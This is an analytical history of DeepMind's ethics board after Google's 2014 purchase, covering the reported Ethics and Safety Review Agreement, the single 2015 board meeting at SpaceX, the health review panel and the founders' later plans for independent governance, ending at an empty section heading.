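# DeepMind's ethics board and its failed attempt to gain independent governance within Google

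## The sale to Google and the promise of an ethics board (2010–2014)

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google bought in January 2014. As part of the purchase, Google agreed to create an ethics and safety board to oversee the most powerful technology the lab might build. The board's only publicly known meeting was in August 2015, and neither company ever published a list of its members. DeepMind's founders then negotiated for years over a separate legal structure with independent directors, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

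Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg started DeepMind in November 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he met Legg, a New Zealander who had written a thesis on machine superintelligence. Suleyman was a friend from Hassabis's schooldays. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Their mission statement was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, according to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), published in The Economist's magazine 1843.

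The founders also thought that such a machine might be a catastrophe. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, Legg said that humanity would probably go extinct eventually, with technology likely playing a part, and ranked AI as the "number 1 risk for this century". *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation* (Bosker, 2014) quoted the remark in the Huffington Post when news of the sale broke. Legg was less certain than the remark suggests. He put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. *Google & DeepMind* (2014), a post on Harvard's blog network, highlighted his worry that an arms race might follow if large companies or governments began to panic in secret.

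DeepMind's founders believed that people who understood the technology's dangers should be the first to build it, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. Suleyman told the newspaper that the goal was to reduce the technology's harms and that they never intended to pause it. This argument depends heavily on who is in charge, so the sale of the company mattered a great deal.

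### What an owner can do, and what a board can do about it

Selling a company normally gives the buyer control of it. A parent that holds all the shares picks the directors, and through them it sets the budget, replaces the chief executive, moves staff to other divisions and decides what happens to the patents and the code. Under English law, a sole shareholder can dismiss a director by a simple vote. It can also rewrite the articles of association, the company's internal constitution, including clauses designed to be hard to change, because all the members together can change such clauses and the parent is the only member.

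An ethics board can be advisory or binding. An advisory board reads papers, asks questions and offers opinions, which management is free to disregard. A binding board has a legal power that management cannot ignore, such as a vote on the budget or a contractual veto that a court will enforce. Both kinds can have the same name and the same eminent members, so an outsider may not be able to tell them apart until the board and the owner disagree about something the owner badly wants.

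### How the sale came about

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, the price of researchers changed his mind. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million. Hinton turned it down and instead held an auction in which companies bid to hire all three. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out. Microsoft dropped out, returned at $37 million, and dropped out again. Baidu and Google kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

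For comparison, DeepMind had raised £2 million from its early backers, £1.4 million of it from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis concluded that he had to sell. Hodson gives a different account, in which DeepMind had plenty of cash, Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games, and Google appealed to them because of its money and computers. The two accounts could both be true, because a lab can be solvent and still be unable to keep its best people once richer companies start paying such sums for them.

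By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that the founders set two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions. Google accepted them. (In 2026, Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that, according to a former employee's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), places no restrictions on killer robots or mass AI spying.) Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

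The story of Facebook's refusal deserves some caution because it comes from a newspaper account published almost ten years later. That account cites three unnamed people for the two companies' interest but does not say who described the conditions. In January 2014, sources close to the negotiations told The Information, a subscription technology news site, that serious talks with Facebook took place in late 2013. The site reported that it was unclear why the talks failed, in a passage reproduced in TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014). This neither contradicts nor supports the later account.

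The sources also disagree on the price, which Google would not disclose. Gannes (2014), in *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M*, broke the news on the technology site Re/code, and Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, repeated her figure for Reuters. The Information reported more than $500 million. The Guardian first printed "a reported $400m (£242m)" and then changed its story to say it understood Google had paid £400 million, or $650 million. The Independent's *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m* was corrected in the same way within hours. Somebody may have confused dollars with pounds. The British papers' £400 million and the $650 million in Metz and colleagues are the same sum in two currencies, and Hodson's $600 million is close to it.

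### The leak and the first reactions

Google did not announce the ethics board. The Information revealed it, citing two people familiar with the deal, and Bosker then confirmed it for the Huffington Post. Google's spokesman would say only that the company had bought DeepMind, and a spokeswoman was just as brief in the AFP report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Weeks later, MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, still called the board "rumored" in its newsletter.

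Hassabis discussed the subject later in 2014 with MIT Technology Review, which reported that he was setting up the board inside Google. In the passage that 9to5Google quoted, he said people at Google needed to be "cognizant of" the risks of advanced AI. He said with a laugh that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, but was already "on the first rungs of the ladder".

Some researchers thought the board was far too early. One, unnamed, told Re/code that it smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that AI was a very long way from needing an ethics discussion. A commenter in *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a LessWrong thread on the sale, replied impatiently to the quotation that AI systems were already flying planes and piloting armed drones. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford publicised the praise of its researcher Stuart Armstrong, who called the board a positive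 step and worried in the nearer term about job losses and mass surveillance. *Google & DeepMind* also welcomed the board but argued that it was insufficient, because Google was gathering AI and robotics talent behind closed doors and the public ought to be asking the same questions.

In the Forbes article *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) noted that most corporate ethics officers are lawyers who check compliance with existing law. Very little law governed AI research at the time, so a board of that type would have had almost nothing to do. They wrote that an internal board may see confidential information and influence management, while outside advisers can speak bluntly because their jobs do not depend on what they say. They also questioned Google's sincerity. News reports had said that DeepMind "pushed" for the board and "insisted" on it, which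 suggested to them that Google was reluctant and might have agreed for the sake of appearances.

A LessWrong commenter thought that this read too much into "pushed for", which might mean only that the idea came from DeepMind. Another said, from memory, that the lab had been considering an ethics board before Google became involved.

Accounts in early 2014 differed widely on what the board would be able to do. The Information wrote that it would devise rules for how Google could and could not use the technology. Jason Inofuentes went further in an Ars Technica article, excerpted by the blog Afflictor, saying the board would have authority over how Google could put AI research into practice. Patrick Lin, one of the two Forbes authors, wanted much less. He told Re/code, in a remark reproduced in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, that an ethics board should merely raise issues that software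 designers might overlook. Even the Forbes article, which was suspicious of window-dressing, asked only whether the board would have "real opportunities to provide input". A purely advisory panel could meet that standard, so Google could have fully honoured its promise while keeping every decision for itself.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

In March 2019 Hodson reported a much stronger version of the promise, contained in a contract that senior barristers in London had drafted and that Google and DeepMind had signed in the year before the acquisition. The contract, called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, gives a governing panel called the Ethics Board control of any "core AGI technology" that DeepMind creates. According to Hodson, this would stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If that is right, the board was never meant to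 be merely advisory, at least on AGI.

The evidence for the contract is thin. Hodson spoke to 25 people for the article, most of them anonymously, but cites only one, a person "familiar with the transaction", for the contract's existence and signing. The same person judged that the agreement gives DeepMind solid legal backing. Hodson quotes none of its clauses. Hassabis refused to be interviewed. DeepMind neither confirmed nor denied the agreement and would not answer detailed questions about it, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

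A second unnamed source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. This fits poorly with the condition that Metz and colleagues describe, which called for an independent board. A board that includes the founders may well be independent of Google, but it is hardly independent of DeepMind. The founders may have cared mainly about independence from Google, but a member of the public with no particular reason to trust either company would want the board to be independent of both.

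### How far such a contract could bind Google

The following assessment of how much the agreement would have restrained Google before anyone built AGI assumes that Hodson's source was right on every point. It is inference from the reported terms and ordinary company law, not reporting.

If DeepMind produced an AGI, Google could not lawfully take it over or release it against the board's wishes, and a court could order Google to stop. The contract's protection before then was much less clear, because it depended on how much of DeepMind's work was covered by the bar on taking intellectual property. If the bar covered all of it, Google would have needed consent to take the code for an Atari-playing program. If it covered only "core AGI technology", Google could use everything else the lab made along the way, including whatever turned out to be profitable, like any other asset of a subsidiary.

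Neither reading covers the budget. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million in 2017, and the £54 million it billed came from other companies in Google's group. An owner in that position can cut the money, ration the computers or make the next grant conditional on more commercial work without breaking a contract about AGI, because none of this takes control of any AGI.

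Google could also have built the technology outside DeepMind. The agreement, as Hodson describes it, covers technology that DeepMind creates. Google already employed Hinton and his students, and it could have moved DeepMind's researchers into its own teams, where the agreement might not have applied to their work. Within days of the purchase, Re/code reported that DeepMind would work directly with Google's search team.

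Hodson's article leaves open who would decide that a system counted as AGI and so triggered the board's jurisdiction. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. If the decision belonged to the board, it could have claimed jurisdiction early, over systems that fell well short, whereas Google might never have accepted that any system qualified.

Enforcement looks like the weakest point of the contract between Google and DeepMind. Google owned DeepMind after January 2014, so it could appoint DeepMind directors who would agree to amend the contract or decline to sue over a breach. The deal could have guarded against this by having the founders sign in their own names, giving an outside trustee the right to go to court, or including a clawback that returned the technology to the founders if Google ignored the board. The "senior barristers" would presumably have thought of at least one of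 these, but there is no report that the agreement contained any of them.

Before AGI existed, the threat Google faced was resignations. Hodson points out that many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to the parent company, and that Google was better off with them in London than at Facebook or Apple. In the early years, this probably protected the founders more than a clause about AGI did. The protection lasted only as long as the founders were willing to leave and could take people with them.

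## What the ethics board did, and the review panels set up beside it (2014–2019)

The only ethics board meeting anyone has described took place on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Isaacson (2023) reports in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, that Musk had put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on the lab. When Musk heard in late 2013 that Google wanted to buy DeepMind, he and a friend tried to raise money to stop the deal. During an hour-long Skype call from a party in Los Angeles, Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, should not control the future of AI. The attempt to stop the deal failed, and Page then agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member.

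### The meeting at SpaceX

The fullest account comes from Metz and colleagues, who cite three unnamed people familiar with the meeting. The group met in a conference room just outside Musk's office, overlooking the rocket factory. Page was there with Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, and Eric Schmidt, its chairman. The others included Reid Hoffman, an entrepreneur who had worked with Musk at PayPal, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Isaacson's shorter list of Page, Hassabis, Schmidt, Hoffman and "a few others" is consistent with this account.

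DeepMind's founders told the group that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He predicted an explosion of disinformation and said the public would blame Google as AI replaced countless jobs. He thought Google would have to share its wealth, through a universal basic income, with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt said the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

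The meeting seems to have ended there. Neither account mentions a vote, a resolution or next steps. Those present disagreed about a forecast, which they could not have settled in an afternoon, and the proposed remedy would have cost Google a great deal of money. Little of the reported discussion concerned control of AGI, which was the reason for having a board. Isaacson reports, in cruder terms, that Musk concluded the council was worthless. Metz and colleagues write that the board never met again.

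### Musk's plans for a rival lab

In Isaacson's account, roughly, Musk concluded that the council was a sham and helped to found OpenAI in response. Isaacson writes that after the SpaceX meeting, Musk started holding dinners about how to counter Google, and then went to see President Obama in May 2015. That would put the meeting in the spring of 2015 or earlier.

The August date in Metz and colleagues makes this story much harder to believe, because it would mean that Musk hosted DeepMind's ethics board seven weeks after agreeing to the outline of a competitor. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. On 24 June he sent an outline of a new lab. A foundation would own the technology, and a group of five, including Musk, Altman and Bill Gates, would decide how to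 use it where the right use was not obvious. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles these emails and other correspondence, most of which came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The August date is probably right. It is exact, three people back the account that gives it, and Isaacson's extract gives no date for the meeting. His chronology is also questionable on a related event, the quarrel in which Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Isaacson places it at a birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues place it at a party in July 2015. Musk testified in April 2026 that it happened in 2015 (Fortune, 2026).

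Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult. His explanation did not depend on the ethics board, and the emails suggest that he had made up his mind before the board met, and possibly before the quarrel. His testimony deserves some caution because he was suing OpenAI over its turn to profit, and it suited him to say he had founded it out of concern for humanity. The judge dismissed his claims after a three-week trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

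OpenAI announced its plans on 11 December 2015. Hoffman was among those who pledged money, so two of the three known outsiders at the SpaceX meeting were now backing a rival. OpenAI had also hired Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had come to Google with Geoffrey Hinton. In a 2025 deposition, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Page, Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep Sutskever, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left. By February 2016 Musk was writing to colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

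In these accounts, no participant has publicly explained why there was no second meeting. But DeepMind could hardly brief Musk on its most sensitive work while he was trying to hire its researchers. His role in OpenAI was enough to end the arrangement even if Google had wanted to continue it, and the August discussion gives little sign that it did.

OpenAI's founders were meanwhile also trying to decide who should control a dangerous technology. In October 2015 Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would start with himself and Musk and might add three others over the following year, according to trial exhibits described by The Verge. By November he wanted bylaws requiring the directors' consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted researchers' employment contracts to refer to the rule. On paper, this power was more practical than a say over AGI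 alone because it could apply to systems well short of AGI, but it left the lab's founders to judge themselves.

### Who sat on the board

DeepMind and Google never clearly answered questions about the ethics board. In mid-2015, shortly before the SpaceX meeting, Suleyman refused to tell reporters who was on the board, how it chose its members or what powers it had. He promised to make this information public in due course. Asked why Google was keeping the names secret, he said he had raised the same point with Page and completely agreed with it. He also said Google was assembling academics, lawyers, economists and others to work on AI ethics, though only three or four people were working on it so far. In December 2016, when the names were still secret, Nature World News (2016) printed much the same answers as though they were from that year.

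In 2016 Hassabis described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople but did not name its members. In January 2017 the Guardian asked who was on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met, and got no answers. Two years later, Hodson reported an unnamed source's claim that all three founders were members. The names of people at the SpaceX meeting became public only in 2023.

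The people named attended the meeting, but that does not prove they were board members. Suleyman may have been there to report to the board, and Ord may have been a guest. Musk is the only person either account of the meeting individually identifies as a member, and Isaacson gives no source for that claim.

The SpaceX group may not be the Ethics Board named in the contract between Google and DeepMind. Hassabis called the board "internal," which is an odd description of a gathering hosted by the head of another company, and none of the people named at SpaceX was there as a lawyer. Perhaps Google and DeepMind convened a council of eminent outsiders, gave up on it when Musk became a competitor, and replaced it with an internal board under the contract. There may instead have been one board whose membership changed, or the contractual board may have existed only on paper, to be used once there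 was an AGI. There is good evidence that the SpaceX group met once. Nobody outside the companies knows how often any other board met, though the companies could easily have said.

### The board against five design questions

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) provides a useful checklist: what a board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has.

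"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" suggests six jobs that might reduce risk. A board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or protect whistleblowers. A board could do any of these jobs now, but the contract reportedly gave DeepMind's board control of AGI, which did not exist. At the SpaceX meeting, the board discussed unemployment. Between 2014 and 2019, DeepMind beat the world's best Go players and handled the medical records of British hospital patients. There is no report that the ethics board reviewed either project.

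The legal structure matters because an internal board's members are employees, and management can disband the board whenever it likes. An external board is a separate legal entity with its own contract, like the Oversight Board that rules on content for Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members. The reported agreement between Google and DeepMind had one feature of an external board, a contract, but there is no sign of a separate entity to hold Google to it.

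Schuett and colleagues think the choice of first members can decide whether a board survives. They favour having a special committee pick the first members and letting the board choose their successors. They would also make it hard to remove members for unwelcome decisions. It is not publicly known how DeepMind's board chose its members, but almost any vetting process should have checked whether Musk planned to compete with the company he was about to oversee.

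An external board can make binding decisions if the company agrees to this by contract. Schuett and colleagues think the worst legal consequence of ignoring such a board would be liability under the contract, which Google could afford, unless a court also ordered the company to stop. They add that a board without legal power can still put pressure on the company by publishing its decisions, and its members can resign in protest. Secrecy removes most of this pressure. If the public doesn't know that someone is on the board, that person's resignation won't embarrass anyone until they also explain what the board was.

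No account describes DeepMind's board as having a budget, staff or a right to see documents. At the SpaceX meeting, the founders told the group about their own work, and the group had to take their word for it. Meta's board, by contrast, had a budget of $20 million a year. Axon, which makes tasers, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and a university policing project provided them with staff.

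### The health panel

DeepMind's most public experiment with outside oversight involved its health division, which Suleyman led. The division built an app called Streams that alerted doctors to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. In spring 2016, New Scientist revealed that the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients, far more than would ever have kidney trouble. In July 2017, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by providing them.

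In July 2016, a few months after the story broke, DeepMind appointed nine unpaid outsiders as an Independent Review Panel. Julian Huppert, a former Liberal Democrat MP, chaired it. The members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service. The panel could question staff, commission outside experts and publish a report each year, but it had no power to stop anything DeepMind did.

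The review panel was much more open than the ethics board, because the public knew who the reviewers were and could read what they wrote. Even so, the panel became controversial. Bracken resigned from it, while Huppert defended it.

The best evidence for Huppert's side is the panel's report of June 2018. The reviewers warned that DeepMind Health might come to exert "excessive monopoly power" over the hospitals it served. Streams used an open standard for medical data, which in principle lets other companies' software connect to the same records. But DeepMind's contract with the Royal Free routed those connections through DeepMind's own servers, so a hospital that later wanted a competitor's app would have to go through DeepMind. The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to be clear about how it meant to make money from health care, and they worried about what Alphabet, the parent company of Google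 and DeepMind since 2015, might one day tell it to do. A panel that existed only for decoration would not have written this, since the point about servers required somebody to read the contracts and understand the engineering.

Later events support the sceptics. The reviewers had worried in print that the parent company might overrule DeepMind's promises. In November 2018, five months after the report, Google announced that the Streams team would move from DeepMind into a new division, Google Health. DeepMind, which had promised never to link patients' data to Google's accounts or products, now said that the data would stay under the hospitals' control. The move also ended the panel, which DeepMind said had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one.

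The panel could usefully find problems and make them public, but it had no say over who owned the health business it reviewed. A right to block any transfer of that business would have made a bigger difference than more reports, but DeepMind could not grant one without Alphabet's agreement. Suleyman did not stay at the lab much longer. Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that DeepMind placed him on leave in August 2019 after controversy over some of the projects he had led.

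### A research unit and a council that lasted a week

In October 2017 DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit meant to study how AI affects areas such as jobs, privacy and fairness. It had a small staff and a group of unpaid outside fellows, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Jeffrey Sachs. The unit had no authority over what DeepMind built or sold, though people sometimes mistook it for the missing ethics board. DeepMind later dropped the name but kept ethics researchers on its staff.

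In March 2019, Google announced its own council for the whole company, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and immediately named its eight members. The council planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions, according to Schuett and colleagues. Employees petitioned against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and critics objected to the appointment of the head of a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was leaving. Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

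DeepMind's secret board drew complaints for years, while Google's public council ended within days because employees and the public objected to who was on it. Publishing the names was still better than keeping them secret, because it revealed those objections before the members had done any overseeing. A secret board with the same members would have had the same problem, and Google would have found out later through a leak.

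### Brin's objection to outsiders

Brin had a more basic complaint about outside overseers. He thought that they serve their own reputations.

There is some truth in this. Reviewers look foolish if they approve a product that later harms people, but they usually escape blame for blocking one that would have helped, because nobody sees the patients it would have saved. That pushes outsiders towards caution. It also gives them a reason to criticise in public when raising a concern privately would do more good. When Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members resigned publicly. They may have acted on principle or to protect themselves, and an observer could not tell which.

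Outside reviewers are useful in large part because they care about their reputations. An academic or an editor values their reputation more than a seat on a panel, so a company cannot easily get them to approve something indefensible. The panel's warning about monopoly power probably helped the reviewers' reputations, but the hospitals also needed to hear it.

Insiders also have interests, and larger ones. At the SpaceX meeting, Google's chairman and its chief executive were the ones who thought worries about jobs were overblown, and their fortunes were largely in Google stock. If self-interest disqualifies an overseer, it disqualifies them first. The sensible response is to have people with different interests check each other, under rules that limit the damage any one of them can do. Even if its members are self-interested, a board can require a majority before it blocks something, publish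 its reasons so that others can judge whether it is grandstanding, and keep trade secrets confidential.

Brin's complaint has more force against a board with a veto than against an advisory one, because a vain director with a blocking vote could stop a product, while a vain adviser would only cause some embarrassment. By then DeepMind's founders were asking for directors with blocking votes, including three independent members on a board of nine. Google could have made a stronger argument than the one about reputations by pointing to Musk's conflict of interest at the SpaceX meeting, which Brin attended. The conflict was commercial, since Musk was planning to build the same technology himself, and a rule requiring members to disclose such plans would have dealt with it.

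## The plans to give DeepMind its own governance (2015–2018)

By the end of 2015, the ethics board had met once, and two of its outside guests were backing a competitor. DeepMind's founders now wanted a legal structure under which Google could be outvoted. DeepMind code-named the talks about this structure Project Mario.

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, gives the fullest account. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and also drew on Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, and on Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. None of these four negotiated for Google, so the book's account of what Google wanted calls for some caution. *Book review* describes most of the book as carefully researched, with small errors such as placing the Future of Life Institute in Oxford.

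The main source for checking Mallaby's account is Olson (2025), *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her book *Supremacy*. She relies largely on unnamed former employees and on people who knew the contracts. Mallaby and Olson agree on a nine-seat board, a new kind of public-interest company and $15 billion of Google's money, but disagree about the order of events. If they spoke to the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and both rely heavily on DeepMind's side of the story.

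### An Alphabet bet with a nine-seat board

Besides Google, Alphabet owns semi-independent companies known as bets. Olson told the podcast Keen On America that DeepMind's founders had examples in companies like Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and Verily, a life sciences company. According to Olson, more than two years after the sale, Google's executives offered DeepMind the same status, with its own profit and loss accounts.

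Mallaby describes a 2016 term sheet, a summary of a deal's main terms written before the final contracts, that would have made DeepMind one of Alphabet's bets, with a "3-3-3" board. DeepMind and Alphabet would each fill three seats, and independent directors would hold the other three. Alphabet would still own DeepMind and its technology, and would still cover any costs that DeepMind's earnings did not.

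Olson lists the board's members as Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg for DeepMind; Page, Brin and Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015; and three independent directors with commercial experience. She describes this board as part of a later plan, so either both plans used the same formula or one of the accounts assigns it to the wrong plan.

The board would have had three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, with five votes needed to pass a motion. To outvote the other, either company would have needed two of the independents. The parent of an ordinary subsidiary wins every vote that matters to it, so this would have been a real concession by Alphabet.

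This count assumes that each group of three votes together. If one founder sided with Alphabet, Alphabet would have four votes and need only one independent, while the other two founders would need all three. If one independent were absent and the other two split, the vote would tie 4–4 and the motion would fail, which would favor the side opposing change.

If Alphabet, as sole shareholder, could appoint and dismiss the independent directors, it would in effect have six votes. The formula was therefore only worth having if a contract stopped Alphabet from using its shares to replace the directors or rewrite the rules.

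### What the votes could not control

If the board had voted 6–3 against moving a research team onto advertising, Alphabet would have lost the vote but still controlled the next year's funding. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind's staff alone cost nearly £17 million a month in 2017, so without another source of cash the lab would fairly soon have had to give in or start dismissing people.

Becoming a bet might even have made this worse, because separate accounts would have made DeepMind's losses visible. Alphabet had already paused Google Fiber, its loss-making internet provider, once it became clear that a return would take decades. Hodson reports that AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated", a reference to Alphabet's frugal finance chief, Ruth Porat.

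Suleyman tried to show that DeepMind could support itself. In Olson's account, Suleyman set up a division called Applied to find uses for the lab's methods in health care, energy and robotics. Another team, of about twenty researchers, improved YouTube's recommendations and Google's ad targeting. A source who knew the contracts said Google had agreed to give DeepMind half of the resulting money. In 2017, DeepMind's billings covered only about a sixth of its costs. Earning more from other Alphabet companies would have improved its accounts but left it just as dependent on Alphabet.

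Alphabet also had leverage over DeepMind's founders and early employees because they had earn-outs, payments from the 2014 sale that they would collect only if they stayed long enough. A source close to the company suggested to Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the founders' earn-outs back by two years. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at around £100 million but doubted that money would determine his decisions. Money might have influenced other employees, however. A vote by DeepMind's directors also could not stop researchers from accepting jobs in Google's own AI teams.

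Alphabet could also have responded to a lost vote by continuing the work elsewhere in the company if it had kept the patents or an unlimited licence to the code. A board with real power would have needed guaranteed funding for several years, staff whose contracts and rewards came from DeepMind, and ownership of what those staff made. The 3-3-3 formula did not by itself provide any of these.

### Walking away

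Google's executives then dropped the plan to make DeepMind an Alphabet bet because, according to Olson, AI and DeepMind had become more important to Google's business than ever. Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders had been looking for a way to separate it from Google without relying on Alphabet's goodwill.

According to Mallaby, they sought $5 billion to re-establish DeepMind as a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among nonprofits. Such a company has no shares. Its members, who normally choose the directors, each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it fails. DeepMind's version would have paid no dividends, so backers could only have given or lent it money, not bought a stake.

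Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited him, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let them go. Hoffman was an odd choice because he was one of the two guests who had gone on to back OpenAI. Hassabis was angry at what Mallaby, in a passage quoted by *Book review*, calls a double-cross. The founders may have turned to Hoffman because they knew very few people who could promise that much money.

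DeepMind's reported loss of £282 million in 2017 was about $360 million at that year's exchange rates. An independent DeepMind would probably also have lost its income from Alphabet, raising the shortfall to about $430 million a year. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted a little over two years and the full $5 billion between eleven and twelve years. But AI costs were rising, and if DeepMind's had grown by 30% a year (an illustrative assumption), the $5 billion would have run out in under six years. DeepMind would also have had to rent or buy the computers it had been using at Google.

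OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but the lab collected only a little over $130 million in its first several years, according to tax filings that Olson cites. Sam Altman found it hard to persuade rich people to fund AGI research with no prospect of a return. DeepMind's founders wanted $5 billion on similar terms. Hassabis would have had to do a lot more fundraising, though according to *Book review* he had sold DeepMind to Google partly because he disliked it.

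The legal position was doubtful too. Under English law an employer generally owns the code and inventions that its staff produce in their jobs, so the new company would have started without AlphaGo or anything else the lab had built since the sale. Directors and senior employees owe loyalty to their company, and arranging finance for a rival before leaving risks a lawsuit. Courts will enforce contract clauses against competing or poaching colleagues if the clauses are reasonable in scope, and Google could have sued a backer who knowingly encouraged people to break their contracts. The founders' own contracts may have been stricter or looser than these general rules.

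The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement might have helped DeepMind a little, but the right to withhold technology from Google did not include the right to take it out of the company.

Even so, the plan made the threat of resignations more credible, because those who left would have had somewhere to go together. This could worry Google even if it was unsure whether the founders would leave or win in court.

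### Pichai's split and the global interest company

In Mallaby's account, Pichai proposed a compromise in 2017. DeepMind's applied work would move into Google, and the research side would become what the founders called a global interest company. A public-interest charter would replace the usual duties to shareholders. Google later added $15 billion over ten years.

According to Olson, the founders compared this company to the United Nations and the Gates Foundation. A nine-seat board would run the business, and six fully independent trustees would keep DeepMind to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would publish the trustees' names and decisions. The founders approached a former US vice president, a former head of the CIA and Barack Obama, and one well-informed source said that several of the people they asked had agreed. In her interview with Keen On America, Olson named Al Gore as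 one of the people they were contacting.

Publishing the members' names and decisions would have fixed the ethics board's most obvious fault, its secrecy. But without the legal power to stop a project, even a former president could only have advised against it, though overruling that advice would have been embarrassing.

It is also unclear who would have owned the company. Olson writes that Alphabet would have kept part of it, and that the founders told their staff it would be a nonprofit in which Google held some of the shares. But a company limited by guarantee has no shares, so either the legal form changed during the talks or the staff heard a simplified version.

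Google would in any case have received an exclusive licence. In one passage Olson says it covered innovations that improve Google's search engine, while most of DeepMind's money and people went to work on medicines, health care and climate change. Elsewhere she mentions an exclusive licence without that limit. If the licence covered only search, DeepMind could have sold a drug discovery tool to anyone and built up its own income. A licence without that limit would have made Alphabet its only commercial customer, leaving DeepMind dependent on Alphabet when the ten years of funding ended.

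The three plans compare as follows. Where the reports are silent, the entries follow from the legal form.

| | Alphabet bet (2016) | Walk-away | Pichai's split (2017–2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Alphabet | No shareholders | Google for applied work; Alphabet keeps a part share of the research company, according to Olson |
| Directors | Three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, three independents | Chosen by the company's members | The same nine-seat formula plus six trustees, according to Olson |
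| Technology | DeepMind, as Alphabet's subsidiary | New work belongs to the new company; existing work probably stays with Google | The research company, with an exclusive licence for Alphabet |
| Costs | Alphabet, less DeepMind's earnings | $5 billion sought, $1 billion pledged | $15 billion from Google over ten years |

Google's $15 billion would have averaged $1.5 billion a year, about four times the 2017 loss and far more than Hoffman and his friends were likely to find. But again assuming that costs grew by 30% a year from their 2017 level, the money would have run out during the tenth year.

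A guaranteed grant would have protected DeepMind from the threat of yearly budget cuts, provided that Google could not stop paying when it disliked a decision. The founders would also have lost something in the split, because Google would have taken the applied side, which Suleyman had built, and most of the work that might have earned DeepMind money.

### Why the founders wanted out and Google did not

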